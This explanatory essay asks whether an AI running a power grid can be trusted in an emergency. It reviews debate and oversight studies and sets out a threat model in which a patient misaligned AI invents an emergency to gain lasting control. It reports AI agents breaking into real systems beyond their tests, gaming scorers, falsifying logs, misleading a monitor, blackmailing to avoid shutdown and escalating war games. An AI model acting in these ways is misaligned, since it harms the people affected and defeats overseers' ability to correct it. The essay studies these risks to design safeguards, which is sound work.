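John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubts that checking is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he thoroughly researched almost anything he owns, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find faults he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He expects safety research delegated to AI to have similar hidden faults. He thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about this, although he is guessing at what Christiano believes. One commenter replied that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features, and that a buyer only needs a product that makes life better.

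Both sides can be right about different tasks. Confirming that a program has a particular security hole only requires trying the attack a critic has described, while certifying that it has none requires considering every possible attack. Debate leaves the judge only the easier task, but it fails if the opponent cannot find the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments, or finds it and says nothing. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, in which case the opponent's silence would not be evidence that the argument is sound.

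### The early experiments

Researchers usually test debate with questions that the judge cannot answer but the experimenters can. Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of debate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make people's answers more accurate. But in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Zhang and colleagues add that the judges made many of their mistakes under consultancy because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

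*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate under debate but less accurate under consultancy, where no opponent rebuts a misleading argument.

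These judges could check what they read unusually well, because debaters could quote the story and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The debates were also short, at no more than 900 words, though the engineer would still need nearly four minutes to read one of that length.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, including some where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. According to Carro and colleagues, debate without such text offered little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It could also make judges less accurate when they were much weaker than the debaters.

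### How success falls as the ability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how a gap in ability between a supervisor and the AI it supervises affects oversight. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to maintain supervision and the other tries to defeat it. In one game, a model judged debates on questions that included many common misconceptions. In the other three, the supervising side had to find a liar in the party game Mafia, detect malicious code hidden in a program, or stop a fictional company's AI from escaping.

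The researchers rated the models with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. If the supervisor's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the supervisor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its rating for general ability, so a weaker model supervising a stronger one may still win if the game favors the supervisor.

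In debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. On the fourth set, the ability of the judge or the debater didn't make much difference. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often because more of their malicious code worked, even though it was no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues then used these results to estimate how often a chain of supervision would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the escape game. A judge choosing at random between two answers would also be right half the time, so the figure for debate is not clearly reassuring. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

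Adding steps to the chain helps only up to a point, because every step must succeed. Suppose a supervisor and an AI 400 points above it in general ability are evenly matched in some game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. A single check would succeed 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each check would succeed about 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. With four equal steps, the chain would succeed only 52% of the time.

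The experimenters knew the answers to the debate questions, the judges were AI models with no human deadline, and their verdicts had no real consequences. The model of debate also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. The researchers acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, which is Yudkowsky's objection.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge all the information the debaters had. Each judge was an AI model that saw a problem and a stronger model's answer, and assessed whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out the rule that turns one grid of colored squares into another.

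Under consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. Under debate, another copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. Nobody told either copy to defend something it judged false.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
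| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 7 or 14 points, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 16 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | No clear gain | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | No gain | 67% and 53% |

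The gains are on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones. The last column covers only cases where the judge's verdict was correct.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings of critic and judge, where the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that these differences explain the results, because they tested just five pairings.

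The critic helped even though it was much more capable than the judge. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it judged answers much better with a critic that could solve five in eight. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, because a critic can help a weak judge even if the judge still makes many mistakes.

The experiment gives Christiano some support. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems but scored 76–91% when they checked answers. This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because random guessing scores about 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a programming problem. All five models were better at checking than at solving, so that difference did not predict whether a model would be useful as a critic.

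In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who also saw the rebuttals. If the same is true of people, an engineer with little time could read one independent objection instead of a full debate. As in the work by Engels and colleagues, the judges were AI models, the questions had known answers, and nothing real was at stake.

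### Whether debate changes people's minds

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI models as judges on ten scientific and technical subjects. In one case, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or only funded research into them before concluding they were not viable. Each judge chose an answer, read a debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

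Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, which could be chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. An engineer who talked only to the grid AI might also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

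An accuracy of 58% is still not much better than a coin toss. Among people who began with a mistaken view of the whole subject, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. Khan's judges did far better, probably in part because they could rely on verified quotations. The judges in this experiment had only the debaters' claims to rely on, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

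Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among people pooled from several of the experiments, 61% of judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an engineer who acted only when that sure would have no usable verdict most of the time.

Combining several people's judgments also helped. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to the more confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion was less useful. In another experiment, people discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy was 63% before and 62% after. With three engineers on duty, the grid company would probably do better to collect their votes separately than to put them on a call.

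Replacing the engineers with AI judges would be faster, but debate did not reliably make those judges more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The two larger models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them less new information. When several copies of one model discussed a question, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

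Debaters can also learn to exploit their judges. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debate training improved answers to mathematical problems but also taught debaters to manipulate the AI judge. In another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues (2026), debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high marks without doing what its trainers wanted. A company that trains its AI on debates might see either effect, or both.

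### A decision in minutes, with no known answer

The difference between the two results for human judges would matter a lot to the engineer. Suppose an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, as in the earlier calculation, and a judge is equally accurate for real and false alarms. If a judge who is right 88% of the time decides that the attack is real, the chance rises to about 42%. If the judge is right 58% of the time, it rises to only 12%. If a needless blackout would do as much harm as a spreading attack, neither verdict would justify cutting off the region.

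Even the better figure comes from easier conditions than the engineer faces. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so one of the two debaters always defended the right answer. In the grid case both could be wrong, for example if the attack is real but has already spread beyond the region.

None of these studies put people under time pressure like the engineer's. Carro and colleagues describe no deadline for reading a debate, and they excluded people who finished the task quickly. Excluding them is sensible in an online survey, where people who rush may not be reading, but it removes the judges whose situation was most like the engineer's. The stakes were also low. Judges earned on average about £10 to £20 an hour, depending on the experiment, and a wrong verdict harmed nobody.

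Some evidence suggests that training can make answers easier to check quickly. In a 2024 experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to check. But the weaker model was checking a single solution, not choosing between two opponents.

The missing experiment would give people a few minutes to judge a question whose answer the researchers did not yet know, with something real to lose if they judged wrongly. Grid operators could supply suitable questions, such as whether an unexplained fault will spread within the hour. Researchers could record the verdicts and score them once the outcome was clear. They would need to compare judges with no help, with one AI's advice, with a single critic's objection and with a full debate. They would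 also need to have some of the AIs try to mislead the judges. They could let some judges make one phone call, to find out how much the verdicts depend on evidence from outside the debate.

Even this experiment would cover only questions that events eventually settle, which may not include whether a blackout was needed.

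## Whether good behavior in ordinary cases carries over to emergencies

When neither an engineer nor a judge of debates can assess tonight's request, the grid company's board must rely on how the AI has behaved before. Nearly all of that behavior occurred on ordinary days. An emergency adds a deadline and puts greater powers within the AI's reach, and either could change its behavior.

### How much a clean record proves

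Suppose the AI has handled n emergencies without a mistake, and each was an independent trial with the same chance of failure, f. The chance of such a run is (1 − f)^n. Statisticians often set the upper limit for f at the value where this chance is 5%. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 50 emergencies without a mistake, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 comparable emergencies. If 100 grid companies ran the same AI and each faced one attack a year, that would take 300 years. A single mistake would raise the number needed to about 47,000. The Air Force's automatic pull-up system completed 1,670 test pull-ups without a failure, which was enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 560. That many tests were possible only because testers could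 fly a jet toward the ground whenever they liked.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. The board may also not need a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, since the break-even rule allows more mistakes when they do little harm compared with the attacks the AI stops. But routine decisions cannot make up for a shortage of emergency cases. Even a million faultless adjustments to the grid's voltage are weak evidence of how the AI would behave when an attacker controls the substations.

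### Why copies and drills count for less

The 100 companies would run copies of one model, so their results would not be independent. An attack that fools one copy will probably fool the others. If the outcomes of any two copies facing the same attack have a correlation of r, a standard correction treats m copies as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent trials. If r is 0.5, 100 copies count as about two independent trials.

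In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took the same test four times and each time attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the test's fictional target. Asking a second copy to check the first would not have revealed the mistake.

Copies of a model can also give different answers by chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put thousands of questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and shuffled the possible answers every time. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. A vote among copies would smooth out this variation but would keep any mistake the copies share. If each system failed in 1% of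 emergencies, three copies with the same flaw could all fail together in one emergency in 100, while three separately built systems that failed independently would all fail together in one in a million.

The company might try to reach 30,000 with drills. Drills count toward that number only if the AI behaves in them as it would in a real attack. An AI that recognizes a drill may behave better than usual because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it expects no real harm. When Anthropic re-enacted the worst break-in with two newer models, they took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to real systems. It also suspects that models trained largely in simulations are inclined to conclude that they are in one. A grid AI with that habit might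 mistake a real attack for a drill and black out a region it would otherwise have spared.

### False urgency as a route to power

An AI that wanted more control would not have to defeat the company's safeguards if the company had already written an exception for emergencies. It would only have to report one. The catastrophic case that worries many safety researchers goes like this:

1. The AI is misaligned, or an intruder controls what it sees.
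2. It behaves well for years, because ordinary cases offer too little to be worth the risk of discovery.
3. It reports an emergency that nobody can check before the deadline.
4. People give it wider powers, or a standing permission does so automatically.
5. It uses them to become hard to remove, for instance by making itself the only system able to run the grid.

A clean record in routine cases offers little protection against an AI that is waiting for an emergency to misbehave. Suppose a board thinks there is a 1% chance that its AI is doing this. An honest AI and a patient dishonest one would both handle 10,000 routine cases without a fault, so the board should still put the chance at 1% afterwards. The record rules out only AIs that misbehave early or carelessly.

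It is still conjecture that an AI would wait for years, invent an emergency to win powers, and then keep them against people's wishes, but parts of this sequence have happened. AI systems have pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want, and experiments have found models whose good behavior depends on what they think earns a reward. If CNN's account is right, a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, though the error was not deliberate. The reason to take the conjecture seriously is that each step would help an AI with almost any long-term aim, and its record would give people no warning.

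### Models that side with their grader

During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave the same way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for reward-seeking. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognize the test if the instructions stated the grader's preference, and act accordingly. Each copy then got a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise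 to a supervisor.

The researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding tests, though more on some than others.

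These versions came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe a product that people used. But they show how good behavior can depend on a condition that an emergency removes. Graders assess the grid AI's spring drills, but its decision on the night of an attack may not be reviewed for weeks, and if that decision gives it enough control, perhaps nobody will be able to correct it at all. Højmark and colleagues expect such models to fail in these circumstances, though they did not test this directly.

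### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed put models in a situation that their tests had not covered, though none involved a false emergency. Testers told the models to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's computer and said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It stated repeatedly that everything was simulated. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from points partway through the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed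 what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Other copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task that depended on the answer. A grid AI already responding to what it took to be an attack might similarly explain away signs of a software fault.

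Mythos 5's stated reasons also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads through records for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left just the actions and their results.

Anthropic had not seen misbehavior this severe in tests before release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits, partly because those exercises seemed to make the model lazy. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks the choice was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior. A grid company comparing the two versions' scores would have had little reason to prefer the safer one.

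Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that the models had aims beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done, which makes the incidents examples of recklessness rather than long deception. The company was judging its own products, though it has agreed to an investigation by METR. The incidents exclude a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

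METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger incident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

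In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in it, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but less reassuring for a company that relies on automatic checks. The investigation was limited because OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, and because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI developers.

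### Language models in simulated crises

War games come closer to the kind of emergency that people fear most. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a game where copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

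In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, and the other 12 had a deadline in the scenario. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the open-ended games that it lost every one it played against another model. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games. Under a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of its games against the other models. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175, a show of nuclear force, to 900.

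For 18 turns of one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it threatened. On the last turn its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, pointed to this pattern and expected a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign, and one of the game's built-in random accidents then escalated it to all-out war. Payne leaves open whether the model built its reputation on purpose, but the outcome for an opponent who trusted the record was the same either way.

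The deadlines came with particular scenarios, whose other features may explain part of the change, and 12 games is a small sample. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was almost too peaceful. Payne argues that developers must test a model's safety under different time limits as well as in different situations. This experiment is the most relevant of the crisis experiments to an AI that will act within a 90-second decision window.

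Other changes of setting can also affect how models behave. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about escalation, but threatened to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model. Three of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike 4 to 8 percentage points more often when the question added that the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

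*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the history of a crisis the same and changed only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear attack, but all of them took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged in later rounds.

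Elbaum and Panter (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They reran the 2024 war game with a small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to write some thoughts about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and its use of nuclear weapons fell to zero. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. But if fewer than 50 words of instruction can make a model escalate less, a few words from a frightened official or an intruder might make it escalate more.

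None of these models controlled a real weapon, and many probably had good reason to treat the exercise as a game, so the results do not show how often an AI would escalate a real crisis. They are better evidence that behavior in one setting poorly predicts behavior in another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that there is still no method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

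### Training that does carry over

The 3/n limit uses only the AI's record of successes and failures. Engineers can open a bridge without first loading it 30,000 times because they understand why it stands. If developers understood why a model behaves well, and had reason to think the cause would still operate in an emergency, they could trust it after far fewer trials.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce good behavior of this kind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes took drastic steps in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Adding an explanation of the AI's values to each example lowered it to about 3%.

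They then trained the model on a different kind of conversation, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The model did not have to act in any of these conversations, yet the training cut misbehavior in the original test to about zero, with a small fraction of the material. This training also led to better results on a separate, broader audit than training on dilemmas like those in the test. In another experiment, stories about AIs behaving well, together with documents about Anthropic's constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

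Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had read first. Anthropic's assessment provides similar evidence. The company's newest models distort evidence less than earlier ones did, even though it had not been closely tracking that fault, so the improvement seems to have carried over from training for other purposes.

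On a hopeful reading, a model can learn reasons and apply them in situations it wasn't trained for, which is a better basis for trust than a long list of rehearsed cases. But researchers have so far measured this effect mostly in fictional dilemmas, and Mythos 5, a later model than the ones in those experiments, still behaved recklessly when it reached the real internet. A board could reasonably count the training in the AI's favor without treating it as a substitute for limits on what the AI can do.

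### Safeguards that do not depend on the AI's reasons

The company can build some protections that work whether the AI is honest, mistaken or lying. None of them involves asking the AI to justify itself, which is sensible because Mythos 5's account of its surroundings misled the monitor.

Independent sensors, such as separate meters at the substations, would block most invented emergencies, but a patient AI could wait for a false reading. A day has 960 periods of 90 seconds, so if the meters gave a false reading in one period out of 1,000, the AI would get an opportunity about once a day. The company would therefore need several kinds of meter that rarely err at the same time. It should also investigate every request the meters block, because an AI trying to exploit a false reading would probably make many such requests.

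A second AI can also check the first, if a different developer built it from different data. Jensen and colleagues found that 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed in their answers to questions about escalation by more than chance would explain. These differences make it less likely that the same trick will fool both systems, though models that learned from much of the same text may still share some errors. Requiring both systems to agree would also mean missing more real attacks. If each recognizes 95% of them and their misses are independent, both will recognize only about 90%. The company would also have to prevent the two from communicating, which OpenAI did not manage with its agents.

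Powers that expire limit what an AI can gain by deceiving people. The four-hour limit on disconnections could be enforced by a timer that the AI could not reset and only a person could extend. Ending the AI's control would then not depend on anyone realizing that it had lied or winning an argument with it. By then people would also have had four hours to look for the attack, instead of 90 seconds.

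A time limit on an AI's emergency powers works only if renewing them is a real decision. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An AI could likewise report a new attack every time its powers were about to lapse. The company could make each renewal harder than the last by requiring consent first from the engineer, then from the board, then from an outside regulator. It could also cap the total hours the powers are in force each year. If the company had already deferred to its AIs on such matters, nobody would be left to refuse a renewal.

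In a long attack, a temporary permission could also expire and end a defense that was working, so the people who can renew it have to be available at night. Some powers do not return to people when the permission expires. The engineer regains control of the switches, but software that the AI has installed on other companies' computers stays there, so a temporary permission should never include installing such software.
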